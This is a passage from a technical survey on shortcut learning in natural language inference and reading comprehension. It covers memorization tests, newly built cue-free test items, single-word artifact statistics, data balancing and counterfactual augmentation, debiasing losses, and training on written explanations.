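In one of several tests for memorization, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis hid a word in each item and asked Qwen to supply it. In tasks with two sentences, Qwen succeeded on 43 to 70% of the items, mostly by copying the word from the other sentence. When the hidden word appeared nowhere else in the item, Qwen succeeded on 23 to 35%, with little difference between MultiNLI and ANLI.

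They also searched the public training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for 13-word sequences from the benchmarks. They found premises from 72% of the items in ANLI's first round but only 21% of those in MultiNLI, probably because ANLI took its early passages from Wikipedia. The models did worse on the damaged version of ANLI than on that of MultiNLI, although ANLI's source text was more likely to have been in their training data.

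Within each dataset, the models did not handle damaged items better when the premises appeared in the training data. Of 80 comparisons across models, datasets and kinds of damage, seven showed a statistically significant difference, some in each direction. About four would be expected by chance.

This is good evidence that having read a premise doesn't help, but memorizing a benchmark item also requires remembering the hypothesis and the label. Too few hypotheses appeared in the training data to test that, and the search would have missed reworded copies. Madaan and colleagues compared scores on whole benchmarks with scores on only the items that did not overlap the pre-training data, and similarly found virtually no inflation on SNLI or MultiNLI.

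The test of surviving cues gave mixed results on MultiNLI. When the researchers deleted nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on items that a hypothesis-only classifier could solve than on the rest. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removed "not", "no" and "never", it lost more on the solvable items. The smaller OLMo and Qwen showed the same pattern. But with nouns deleted, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the solvable items than on the rest, and Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference. Nobody outside the companies knows what these three models trained on, so they may have memorized MultiNLI.

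### Items that no model had seen

To rule out memorization, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built 368 new items. Most used premises from Wikipedia articles and news summaries that first appeared after September 1, 2026. GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Maverick, which were not among the models tested, wrote the hypotheses for these items in two styles. For the MultiNLI style, they received the original instructions to crowd workers and examples from the dataset. For the cue-free style, their instructions prohibited the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Another 52 pairs came from successive versions of the same Wikipedia article.

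Fourteen volunteers, none of them native English speakers, labeled the items without seeing the intended labels. Most items had just one annotator. The researchers kept an item only if every annotator chose the intended label, which left 168 items in the MultiNLI style and 148 cue-free items.

The two styles differed in their cues. Among contradictions, 39% of those in the MultiNLI style contained a negation word, compared with none of the cue-free ones. A hypothesis-only classifier trained on MultiNLI scored 65.5% on the new MultiNLI-style items, 54.3% on MultiNLI itself and 41.9% on the cue-free items. The new MultiNLI-style items thus have stronger cues than MultiNLI, as one would expect of text written by language models. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, found that a simple classifier could label more than 60% of model-written hypotheses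 correctly from the presence of ten words, while a classifier using ten words from the human-written SNLI barely beat the majority baseline.

This table gives accuracy on intact cue-free items, then R for both styles after two kinds of deletion. Grok was not tested with only nouns and verbs.

| Model | Cue-free, intact | No nouns, MultiNLI style | No nouns, cue-free | Only nouns and verbs, MultiNLI style | Only nouns and verbs, cue-free |
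|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97.3% | 72 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 98.0% | 75 | 57 | 50 | 62 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 94.6% | 73 | 54 | 59 | 74 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 98.0% | 54 | 45 | 50 | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 94.6% | 60 | 51 | 56 | 69 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.6% | 53 | 49 | 46 | 70 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 93.2% | 52 | 37 | 42 | 68 |
| Grok 4.7 | 93.9% | 50 | 42 | – | – |

With nouns deleted, all eight models kept more of their performance on the MultiNLI-style items. Each style had fewer than 170 items, so a difference as small as DeepSeek's could easily be due to chance, but Qwen's 25-point difference could not. Grok followed the pattern here, although it had not on the old benchmarks. Memorization cannot explain the results, because the items did not exist when the models were trained.

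When only nouns and verbs remained, the seven models tested kept more of their performance on the cue-free items than on the others. The cue-free hypotheses are longer, which might make them more vulnerable to any deletion, but that would not produce this reversal.

The reversal is weaker evidence that the models treated words such as "not" as shortcuts, because these words also carry meaning. Suppose a premise says that a bridge opened in October and the hypothesis says that it did not. With only nouns and verbs left, both sentences describe a bridge opening in October, and a careful reader would answer "entailment". Deleting "not" therefore hurts both a model that understands negation and one that merely associates the word with contradiction.

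The comparison within the MultiNLI-style items partly addresses this. When nouns were deleted, the models lost 11 to 28 fewer points on the items that the hypothesis-only classifier had solved than on the other items, and the difference was reliable for seven of the eight models. The classifier used only the hypothesis, so the words that helped it can suggest the label without the premise. But the models could still have been comparing those words with what remained of the premise.

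### When prior knowledge keeps the score up

A model can also do well on damaged text because it learned the answer during training. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested this with 1,519 yes/no questions from BioASQ, a yearly competition in biomedical question answering. *BioASQ Synergy* explains that biomedical experts write the questions and supply the answers and relevant passages from the research literature. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis damaged the passages but left the questions intact.

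The questions contained no obvious cues. A classifier that saw only the questions scored 64.5% on recent test sets, slightly below the 64.9% from always giving the more common answer. Yet five language models kept 64 to 89% of their above-chance performance without the passage, compared with 26 to 51% on MultiNLI without the premise. Performance here is the probability that a model rates "yes" higher for a random question whose answer is yes than for a random question whose answer is no. This measure was chosen because the models tended to answer "yes" to everything when the evidence was poor.

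The models retained 83 to 96% of their performance when the passages were reduced to nouns and verbs. This is partly because a model that hardly needs a passage cannot lose much when words are removed from it. But when the researchers counted only the performance that the passage added beyond the question alone, four of the five models kept 51 to 73% of it, compared with at most 25% on MultiNLI. Removing function words therefore does not cause as large a loss on all benchmarks as it does on MultiNLI.

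The high BioASQ scores most likely come from medical knowledge learned in pre-training. The models that McKenna and colleagues tested similarly used memorized facts in inference tasks.

Prior knowledge may have affected the ANLI results too. Given only the hypothesis, GPT-4o kept 37% of its performance on ANLI but 26% on MultiNLI, although ANLI has fewer of the known cues. Many ANLI hypotheses are about people and events described in Wikipedia, so GPT-4o may sometimes have labeled them using facts from its training data.

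### Accuracy when nothing is missing

On the intact cue-free items, all eight models scored between 93% and 98%, only 0.8 to 5 points below their scores on the intact MultiNLI-style items. If the models needed the known cues to label a pair, their scores should have dropped far more, so current models can evidently draw these inferences without those cues.

This result is compatible with the models using cues on damaged text. A person labeling a pair without its nouns would probably also treat a remaining "never" as a hint, but read an intact pair properly. Deletion tests show what a model can use when information is missing, which may differ from what it uses when the text is intact. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that understanding a MultiNLI pair is "sufficient for a high score but not necessary".

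The new items are easier than most test data, because the researchers discarded any on which a volunteer disagreed with the intended label. MultiNLI contains many disputable items. Madaan and colleagues examined 40 of Llama 3.1 405B's errors on it and found some room for interpretation in every one. The new items are also "cue-free" only in the sense that they lack known cues in the hypothesis. A model might still get help from word overlap between the sentences or from patterns in how the two models that wrote the items phrase things. The same eight models scored between 51% and 78% on the harder inferences in ANLI with no words deleted.

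## Why models learn shortcuts, and what changing the data or the training loss achieves

The cue-free items that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis built lacked only the cues that researchers already knew about. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a definition of an artifact that doesn't depend on knowing the cues in advance. They argue that in a language understanding task no single word should help predict the label by itself, because the words around it can always change what it contributes. "Amazing" appears mostly in favorable film reviews, but a reviewer can use it sarcastically or deny that a film was amazing. They call a task a competency problem if every label is equally likely given any one word. In data for such a task, any correlation between a single word and a label is an artifact, whether the word is "cat" or "not".

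### Measuring single-word correlations

To find artifacts, Gardner and colleagues compute a z-statistic for each word and label:

z = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n* ).

Here *n* is the number of times the word appears, *p̂* is the share of those uses that have the label, and *p*₀ is the share expected if the word and label were unrelated, which is 1/3 for SNLI. The denominator is how far *p̂* typically falls from *p*₀ by chance.

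Suppose a word appears in 1,000 hypotheses, and half of them are contradictions. The numerator is 0.5 − 0.333, or 0.167, the denominator is 0.0149, and z is about 11. If the word appeared only 20 times, again half in contradictions, z would be 1.6, which could easily be chance. Unsmoothed PMI is 0.41 in both cases. SNLI has about 28,000 distinct words, so some will get a fairly high z by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore use a strict threshold, a z of about 5.

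Many more words pass this test than a ranking by PMI would suggest. The words "for" and "to" have the highest z for neutral, and "there" has the highest for entailment. All three are very common and appear slightly more often with one label than with the others.

To test whether a model learns such correlations, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a copy of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT, that other researchers had fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. The model gave the label a higher probability for the high-z words, by 14.7 points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral, so it had evidently learned the correlations. But the model had no other evidence to use when it saw only one word, and Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that it may treat the same word differently in a full sentence.

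### How small preferences produce artifacts

A writer needs only a mild preference to create an artifact. Gardner and colleagues model this with a task that has two labels. Without bias, half the examples containing "amazing" would be positive and half negative. Now suppose that a writer who thinks of a negative example with "amazing" discards it with probability *r* and thinks of another. For every positive example that survives, only 1 − *r* negative ones do, so the positive share becomes

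1 / (2 − *r*).

If *r* is 0.1, the share is 52.6%. With 1,000 uses of the word, z is 1.7, so the imbalance is hard to distinguish from chance. With 10,000 uses, z is 5.3. Collecting more data in the same way makes the artifact easier to detect but doesn't shrink it. Gardner and colleagues claim only that the resulting data looks similar, not that people really write like this.

Hiring more writers helps if they have different habits, because these partly cancel out. It doesn't help with shared habits, which can arise when writers all read the same worked example, as SNLI's workers did. Gardner and colleagues suggest reducing such priming by using pictures as prompts or giving writers random words to include.

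A high z shows that a correlation is real, but the correlation may still help a model very little. If 52.6% of the examples containing a word are positive, guessing "positive" for all of them beats chance by 2.6 percentage points. A model that combines thousands of such words can gain more, as the hypothesis-only classifiers do.

### Which correlations are a problem

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that single-word correlations have several causes and are not equally harmful. For example, the sentence "the pizza was amazing" might come from reviews in which both "pizza" and "amazing" go with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentiment unchanged, whereas replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. The correlation with "pizza" depends on what these reviewers like to eat, so it could reverse among other reviewers. The correlation with "amazing"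 is much less likely to reverse, because the word itself expresses praise.

Correlations also arise when nobody is biased in the ordinary sense. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of positive sentences use a negation ("isn't disappointing") and 30% of negative ones do ("isn't delicious"). If the two kinds of sentence are equally common, 75% of the sentences with a favorable adjective are positive, and 75% of those with a negation are negative. Both correlations disappear only if exactly half the sentences of each kind use a negation, and people don't write that way. Even then, adding or removing a "not" would reverse a sentence's sentiment, so a word can affect the label without being correlated with it.

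Eisenstein recommends focusing on words that predict the label even though changing them wouldn't affect it. Finding these words requires knowledge of the task, because word counts don't show how changing a word would affect the label.

This advice works better for film reviews than for inference. Adding "not" to a hypothesis or changing "dog" to "cat" often changes the correct label. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) argues that cues like these, which affect the correct label, are the more common kind in language tasks. A model that learned to ignore "not" would do worse at inference, because it needs to use the word together with the premise.

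Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, challenge the goal of balanced data more directly. Their toy training set has two positive texts, "very good" and "not bad", and two negative texts, "very bad" and "not good". Each word appears equally often with both labels, so the set meets the competency condition. A model can still memorize the word pairs, and it will then label "not very good" positive because it contains "very good". Balancing the pairs too would mean adding each text again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn. The same holds for longer texts once every combination of words is balanced. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate amount of balancing could remove every misleading correlation while keeping enough of the useful ones.

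Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that full balance is desirable. Texts leave most things unsaid, so readers rely on defaults, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. A model trained on data without such regularities would not learn these defaults. This is a fair point about texts that omit something, but defaults do harm when the text supplies the answer. The language models that McKenna and colleagues tested accepted hypotheses that matched what they had learned in training, regardless of the premise. Schwartz and Stanovsky propose that a model should sometimes abstain or ask the user when the context is insufficient. They concede that partial balancing still helps models generalize.

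Much of the disagreement is about what the data is for. Gardner and colleagues accept "amazing" as a useful cue for sorting reviews, and object to it only when the data is meant to test language understanding.

### Why models learn the easier rule

Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, tested how the share of shortcut questions in the training data affects what a model learns. They made two versions of several thousand SQuAD items. In one example, the question asks who received an honor that the passage describes in different words. The hard version of the passage mentions two people, Beyoncé and Lisa, so a model has to recognize the paraphrase to choose between them. The shortcut version leaves out the sentence about Lisa, so a model can answer "Beyoncé" by picking the only person mentioned.

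Lai and colleagues tested word matching in the same way with a second dataset. The hard passage contains only a paraphrase of the answer sentence, while the shortcut passage also contains the original, which shares most of its words with the question. They produced the paraphrases by machine translation from English to German to Chinese and back to English. In a sample of 80 items, 76 were still answerable after paraphrasing.

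They then trained BiDAF and BERT on mixtures with 0% to 90% shortcut questions. On the first dataset, BiDAF's F1 on hard test questions was 69% with no shortcut questions in training and 55% when they made up 90%. Its score on shortcut questions changed little. BERT scored higher overall but showed the same decline, and both models also declined this way on the second dataset.

The shortcut was also easier to learn. When BERT trained on only one kind of question, it reached 90% F1 on its training data after 250 steps for shortcut questions and 350 for hard ones. Lai and colleagues also limited how much of BERT's last layer could contribute to the answer. To reach 91%, BERT needed 96 of the layer's units for shortcut questions and 384 for hard ones.

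In mixed training, the models learned to answer shortcut questions first. When 10% of the training questions had shortcuts, the gap between BiDAF's scores on shortcut and hard questions peaked at 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as the model learned to answer more of the hard ones. When 90% had shortcuts, its score on shortcut questions quickly reached about 85%, and its score on hard questions then hardly changed for 800 steps. Lai and colleagues suggest that once a model can answer most training questions using a cue, the few remaining errors do little to make it learn anything harder. MultiNLI is a more extreme case, because only 261 of its nearly 400,000 training pairs contradict the word overlap rule that HANS tests.

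However, as the share of shortcut questions in the experiment rose from 0% to 90%, the number of hard training questions fell by 90%, and having fewer hard examples would lower the score even if shortcut questions did no harm. Training on the remaining hard questions alone would have separated the two effects. The order of learning is better evidence for the proposed mechanism because it appears within a single training run.

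### Deleting examples

The simplest remedy is to delete the examples that carry the cue, but this can create a strong new artifact. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes the word a sign of the other two labels. If 1,000 uses remain, half in entailed hypotheses and half in neutral ones, *p̂* is 0.5 for both labels instead of the expected one third, so the z-statistic is again about 11.

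Deleting only some of the contradictions can balance the word, but it can also remove most of the word's examples. If 900 of a word's 1,000 uses are in contradictions and the other two labels have 50 each, the researcher has to delete 850 examples. This also changes the balance of the other words in those examples. Deletion can't balance a phrase that appears with only one label. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) counts 1,784 uses of "nobody is" in SNLI's training data, all in contradictions. Removing that cue by deletion would remove the phrase from the dataset, so a model would never see it used.

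Filters that don't target particular words can do better. Swayamdipta and colleagues selected "ambiguous" SNLI examples, on which a model's confidence in the right label fluctuates during training, and found that models trained on them generalized better. Gardner and colleagues compared a balanced sample of these examples, about a quarter the size of SNLI, with a random sample of the same size. The ambiguous sample had far fewer words that correlated significantly with a label, including fewer with only a weak correlation.

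Other filters use a model as an adversary and discard the examples it solves easily. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the result as an arms race. Scores on HellaSwag, which was built this way, rose from 47% for the first models to 93% for a later one, and scores on its predecessor, SWAG, rose from 59% to 86%. Schwartz and Stanovsky take this as a sign that stronger models pick up subtler cues. Rising scores alone can't establish that, because a stronger model may also be better at the task. Chandak and colleagues provide more direct evidence for HellaSwag, where a model they fine-tuned on the answer options alone scored 87%.

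### Adding edited examples

Researchers can also add examples in which a cue goes with a different label, instead of deleting the contradictions that contain it. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to make such examples from about 2,500 SNLI pairs. Some workers revised the premise, once for each of the other two labels, and others did the same with the hypothesis. They had to avoid unnecessary changes. For example, the hypothesis "There is an elderly woman in a crowd" follows from a premise about an elderly woman pushing a wheelchair in a crowd. Changing "woman" to "person" in the premise makes the pair neutral.

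When workers edit only the premise, the same hypothesis ends up with all three labels, so none of its words can predict the label within that set. Kaushik and colleagues checked this with a model that saw only hypotheses. It scored 60.2% on SNLI's test items when trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs, 44.0% when trained on the same number of pairs with most of them revised, and 32.4% when trained on only revised pairs. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7%.

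The table gives the accuracy of BERT models that read both sentences.

| Training data | Ordinary SNLI | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 ordinary pairs | 77.8% | 44.6% | 66.1% |
| 1,670 ordinary and 6,600 revised pairs | 73.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| 500,000 ordinary pairs | 90.4% | 54.3% | 74.3% |

For training sets of equal size, the revised pairs raised accuracy on revised premises by 20 points and lowered it on ordinary items by 4.3 points. Any remedy that works should lower accuracy on ordinary items somewhat, because the old cues still predict the label there and a model that stops using them loses some correct guesses.

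More ordinary data also helped. BERT scored 10 points higher on revised premises when trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs than on 8,300, and it beat the model trained on revised pairs on both of the other tests. But the revised hypotheses are a weaker test of shortcuts than the revised premises. A hypothesis-only model trained on all of SNLI scored 53.2% on the revised hypotheses and 15.4% on the revised premises, so the workers who rewrote hypotheses seem to have repeated the habits of SNLI's original writers.

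The gain on revised premises may also come partly from familiarity, since workers produced the training and test revisions by the same procedure. Kaushik and colleagues tested sentiment models on text from other sources. A BERT model trained on original and revised film reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews, compared with 80.0% for one trained on the same number of reviews, all original. Its advantage was about four points on both Yelp reviews and tweets. They ran no such test for inference, but Gardner and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Huang, Liu and Bowman, which found that adding the revised pairs to SNLI's training data did not improve generalization.

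Gardner and colleagues offer a possible reason why edits sometimes fail. Edited data is free of single-word artifacts if the edits change the label about half the time, though this result relies on strong assumptions that they admit human editing can't meet. In the contrast set for BoolQ, edits to questions containing a given word typically changed the answer 43% of the time, and nearly all the artifacts disappeared. In the contrast set for film reviews, every edit changed the label, and the edited reviews had about as many artifacts as the originals. That analysis covers only the edited texts. When Kaushik and colleagues combined original and revised reviews, words that the workers had left unchanged, such as "romantic" and "horror", stopped predicting the sentiment because they now appeared equally often with each label.

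### Counterfactuals written by language models

Workers in Kaushik and colleagues' study spent about four minutes on each revised sentence. Román Jaimes used GPT-5 mini for this work instead. He ranked the word pairs in SNLI's hypotheses by PMI multiplied by the logarithm of their count, and sampled 14,631 training examples containing the top-ranked pairs. GPT-5 mini then rewrote each premise so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. For example, "The boys are outside" contradicts a new premise in which the boys jump on a trampoline inside. GPT-5 mini and a second language model checked each rewrite, and he discarded any that either model rejected.

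He then took an ELECTRA-Small model already trained on SNLI and continued training two versions of it. One used only the sampled examples and their rewrites. The other used these mixed with an equal number of ordinary examples, with new ordinary examples drawn for each pass through the data.

| Further training | Ordinary SNLI | Consistency on original and rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 63.5% |
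| Sampled examples and rewrites only | 84.1% | 81.0% |
| The same, mixed with ordinary examples | 88.4% | 81.0% |

As with contrast sets, consistency requires the right label on both the original and the rewrite, so a model that ignores the premise scores zero. Mixing in ordinary data reduced the drop in score on ordinary items from 5.3 points to 1.0 without lowering consistency. This is the easiest improvement among these experiments, although the result comes from one small model.

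The same procedure produced the training and test items, with the same language model writing the premises, and Román Jaimes did not use an independent challenge set such as HANS. The rewriting also created a new pattern, because it turned contradictions into entailments and vice versa but never produced a neutral pair. In the new data, "nobody is" therefore appears with contradiction half the time, with entailment half the time and never with neutral. Román Jaimes describes 50% as chance level, but with three labels chance is a third. By the z-statistic, this pattern is as strong an artifact as the one left by deleting contradictions with "no". A model could learn to rule out "neutral" from the phrase alone, though it would still need the premise to choose between the other two labels.

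### Training alongside a biased model

Researchers can also leave the data as it is and change the training loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, first train a deliberately biased model on known cues only, such as the hypothesis without the premise. They then train the main model in combination with the biased one, so that learning the same cues again would do little to reduce the loss.

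One way to combine them is a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label and rescales the results to add up to 1:

*p*(label) = *m*(label) × *b*(label) / Σₖ *m*(*k*) *b*(*k*).

Here *m* is the main model's probability, *b* is the biased model's, and the sum runs over the three labels *k*. The loss depends on the combined probability *p*, and training changes only the main model. At test time, only the main model makes predictions.

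Suppose a hypothesis contains "not", and the biased model gives contradiction a probability of 0.8 and the other labels 0.1 each, while the main model gives each label a third. If the right answer is contradiction, its combined probability is 0.8. The loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, is 0.22, compared with 1.10 for the main model alone, so the example changes the main model little. If the right answer is entailment, its combined probability is 0.1 and the loss is 2.30. Even if the main model gave entailment 0.8 and the other labels 0.1 each, the combined probability of entailment would be only 0.47, so training keeps pushing the main model to find evidence in the premise that outweighs the cue.

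Clark and colleagues point out that the cues they target are essential to the task, so they can't be hidden from the model. A product of experts suits such cues because the main model still reads a word like "not" and can learn what it does to a sentence. He, Zha and Wang applied their version to three inference models on SNLI and MultiNLI, with the aim of reducing errors such as judging that "I love dogs" contradicts "I don't love cats".

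The method protects only against cues that the biased model can use. A hypothesis-only model cannot detect words shared with the premise, so the main model can still learn to rely on them. A biased model may also get an answer right by using valid information, such as the fact that experts are sentient, and the main model then gets less training signal to learn it too. The main model should lose some accuracy on ordinary test data, because it was trained in combination with the biased model, which is removed at test time.

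Researchers were slower to adopt such methods in reading comprehension. In 2022, *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* found that the field lacked public challenge sets for comparing mitigation techniques, as well as some techniques that were prominent elsewhere.

*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) describes a different change to training. It blends the model's internal representation of an example that fits the shortcut with that of another example that has the same label but doesn't fit it. This weakens the cue while keeping the label correct. For inference, this could mean blending a contradiction that contains "not" with one that doesn't.

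### Using gradients to find shortcut examples

A more recent method tries to detect the harmful examples during training, without a list of cues. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, call it Shortcut-Aware Reasoning Training, or SART. It uses each example's gradient, the direction in which the example would change the model's parameters. SART treats an example as a likely shortcut example in two cases:

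- Its gradient points in a different direction from the average gradient on a small validation set that contains no shortcut.
- Most of its gradient comes from the words of the final answer, and little from the reasoning steps before it.

SART combines the two signals into a score *S* and multiplies the example's influence on training by e^(−3*S*). It also edits the gradients of suspect examples, halving the part that comes from the answer and removing the part that lies along the validation gradient. This removal makes sense when an example's gradient opposes the validation gradient, but SART also does it when the two agree weakly, which removes the helpful part.

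Cao and colleagues tested SART on three artificial tasks, using a model with only 3.2 million parameters. One task is to determine whether two numbers add up to at least 10, and the shortcut is to check whether the first is at least 5. Averaged over the tasks, accuracy on test items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer rose from 19.4% with ordinary training to 87.9% with SART. On items where the shortcut works, it rose from 68.8% to 92.5%. Down-weighting and gradient editing, each used alone, reached only about 40% on items where the shortcut fails.

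The gain is far larger than any in the experiments on SNLI, but the problem was also easier in two respects. First, SART had 500 validation examples that all followed the true rule, alongside 2,000 training examples. Anyone with that much clean data could train on it directly, but none of the eleven methods in the comparison did. For SNLI or SQuAD, nobody has a validation set known to be free of shortcuts. Second, 70% of the training examples followed the shortcut rule instead of the true one, so most of the training labels were wrong where the rules disagreed. In SNLI the labels are mostly right and the cue correlates with them, so a method like SART has much less to detect.

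Cao and colleagues also argue that training a model on written reasoning doesn't remove shortcuts, because the model can learn to write plausible steps and still take its answer from the cue. Their experiments don't test this, since they never compare models trained with and without written reasoning.

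## Experiments that fine-tune models on written explanations

Camburu and colleagues created e-SNLI by paying 6,325 crowd workers to explain the labels in SNLI, which lets researchers compare models trained with and without written reasoning. The dataset has one explanation for each training pair and three for each development and test pair. Other researchers had already documented the shortcut cues in SNLI, so e-SNLI became the usual dataset for testing whether rationales reduce shortcuts in inference.

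### How workers explained the labels

A worker saw both sentences and the correct label, highlighted the words that mattered most, and wrote an explanation using at least half of them. For contradictions, workers had to highlight words in both sentences. For neutral pairs, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis, where the unsupported detail appears. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the premise and walks away empty-handed in the hypothesis. The worker wrote, "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

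Some workers wrote their explanations by putting the two sentences into a template, such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues searched for these templates and collected new explanations for the 11% of pairs that had them. They estimated the final error rate at 9.6% overall and 19.6% for entailment, where workers often justified only one of several differences between the sentences. *NILE* (2020), which presents a later system for explaining inference labels, also drops every training example whose explanation repeats the whole premise or hypothesis, leaving about 532,000 examples.

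### Correct reasons are harder to guess than labels

Camburu and colleagues first tested whether cues in the hypothesis are enough to write a correct explanation. On the first 100 test items, a model that saw only the hypothesis got 66 labels right. A similar model trained to write explanations got 6.83 explanations right, counting partial credit. The researchers conclude that the cues are about a tenth as useful for explanations as for labels.

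The ratio exaggerates the difference, because guessing gets a third of the labels right but almost no explanations. A comparable network given both sentences wrote correct explanations for only 49.8% of the items. Without the premise, that share fell to 6.8%, while label accuracy fell much less steeply, from about 84% to 66%. A correct explanation therefore depends much more on the premise than a correct label does.

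This gives a reason to hope that training on explanations will make models read the premise, but it doesn't show that they will use what they read to choose the label. Camburu and colleagues' answer-first model got 84.0% of SNLI's test labels right, the same as a model trained without explanations. In a sample of 100 items, it labeled 80 correctly, but only 34.7% of its explanations for those 80 were correct. Camburu and colleagues chose this model for its label accuracy alone, which may have made its explanations worse.

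The results on other datasets are less encouraging. Without further training, the answer-first model labeled 57.2% of MultiNLI items correctly, compared with 57.0% for the model trained without explanations. The score should have risen more if the model had learned from explanations to use a more general method instead of cues specific to SNLI. When the model labeled an item correctly, its explanation was correct only 1.9% of the time, and most of the other explanations were nonsense or off-topic.

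### What the order of the output allows

Let *x* be the input, *a* the answer and *r* the rationale. An answer-first model assigns them the probability

P(*a*, *r* | *x*) = P(*a* | *x*) × P(*r* | *x*, *a*).

The first factor does not contain *r*, so the rationale cannot influence the answer it follows. It can matter only through training, which minimizes

−log P(*a* | *x*) − log P(*r* | *x*, *a*).

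Both terms depend on the same weights. Learning to write that holding a stick requires hands may therefore change how the model represents the premise, which may improve its labels. It may also use up capacity that the model needs to predict labels.

A rationale-first model reverses the factors, giving P(*r* | *x*) × P(*a* | *x*, *r*). The answer can then depend on the rationale, but it can still depend on a cue in *x*. Camburu and colleagues removed the direct dependence on *x* with a pipeline whose second model received only the explanation. Label accuracy fell to 81.7%, while the share of correct explanations rose to 64.3%.

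As Wiegreffe and colleagues pointed out, the first model can still use a cue to pick the label it explains. Even a poor explanation can then reveal that label through wording such as "does not imply", and often does. A classifier given only the human explanations recovered 96.8% of the labels. The pipeline's labels were right more often than its explanations, so some correct labels must have come from explanations that were wrong or incomplete.

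Koulakos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing adversarial robustness in Natural Language Inference using explanations*, found a similar gap with newer models. Their best pipeline labeled 88.0% of the test items correctly, compared with 90.1% for an ordinary BERT classifier. In a sample of 100, only 77% of the pipeline's explanations supported the correct label.

They then attacked both systems with programs that swap words for near-synonyms until the predicted label changes. One program, TextFooler, succeeded in 88% of its attempts on BERT and 81% on the best pipeline when it edited the hypothesis. When it edited the premise, two of the four pipelines ended up slightly less accurate than BERT. These attacks test for oversensitivity. A model that relies on "not" has the opposite fault, overstability, so the attacks provide little evidence about SNLI's artifacts.

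### Answer-first training on ordinary data

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested answer-first training directly. They fine-tuned six models, two sizes each of T5, BART and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters, on between 1,000 and 100,000 SNLI pairs. They trained the baseline models only on the labels. They trained the others on each pair twice, once with the label alone and once with the label followed by its e-SNLI explanation, because this had worked better in early trials. With five random seeds per setting and a second task, the study required fine-tuning more than 700 models.

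They used five measures of robustness:

- accuracy on the revised SNLI pairs that Kaushik and colleagues collected;
- accuracy on HANS, where word overlap can mislead;
- accuracy on the SNLI test items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong;
- accuracy on a hard subset of 333 test items, whose artifacts, identified with the z-statistic, all point to a wrong label;
- the gap between accuracy on that subset and on 76 easy items, whose artifacts all point to the right label.

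With little training data, rationales made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust. With more data, rationales lowered accuracy on both sets of hard SNLI items for every model except BART-large, and widened the gap between easy and hard items for every model except BART-large and T5-large. Both T5 models did worse on HANS with rationales at every data size. Within each family, the larger model generally gained more from rationales or lost less.

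Ross and colleagues also trained models on shuffled rationales, so each pair came with an explanation written for a different pair. If rationales help only by giving the model more to learn, which can reduce overfitting, shuffled ones should help too. These are the results for BART-large with 1,000 training pairs, with standard errors over five seeds shown as ±.

| Test | No rationales | Change with real rationales | Change with shuffled rationales |
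|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 84.6% | +1.1 ± 0.2 | −0.6 ± 0.4 |
| Revised pairs | 71.2% | +1.8 ± 0.3 | −2.1 ± 0.5 |
| HANS | 50.2% | +0.4 ± 0.2 | +0.9 ± 0.5 |
| Items a hypothesis-only classifier misses | 73.7% | +1.6 ± 0.4 | −1.8 ± 0.5 |
| Hard subset | 73.8% | +2.0 ± 0.9 | −2.5 ± 1.6 |

The gain of 2.0 points on the hard subset is about seven of the 333 items and slightly more than twice its standard error. The loss of 2.5 points with shuffled rationales could be chance. The results on the revised pairs are more certain and in the same direction, so the content of the rationales seems to matter. However, accuracy on ordinary SNLI also rose, by about half as much as on the hard subset, so part of the gain is general improvement rather than robustness.

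HANS tells little at this data size, because the scores stayed close to 50% with every kind of training.

### Explaining why the other answers are wrong

The second task was commonsense question answering. In one example, the question is where to get a dog if you don't have one, and the choices are a pet store, outside, a neighbor's house, a park and a rug. The dataset has three kinds of human explanations. Positive ones explain why the right answer is right, negative ones explain why the others are wrong, and combined ones do both. The table shows how each kind changed accuracy on a hard subset, built the same way as the SNLI one, after training on 1,000 questions.

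| Model | Positive | Combined | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | +1.4 ± 0.8 | +0.3 ± 1.2 | −2.5 ± 1.2 |
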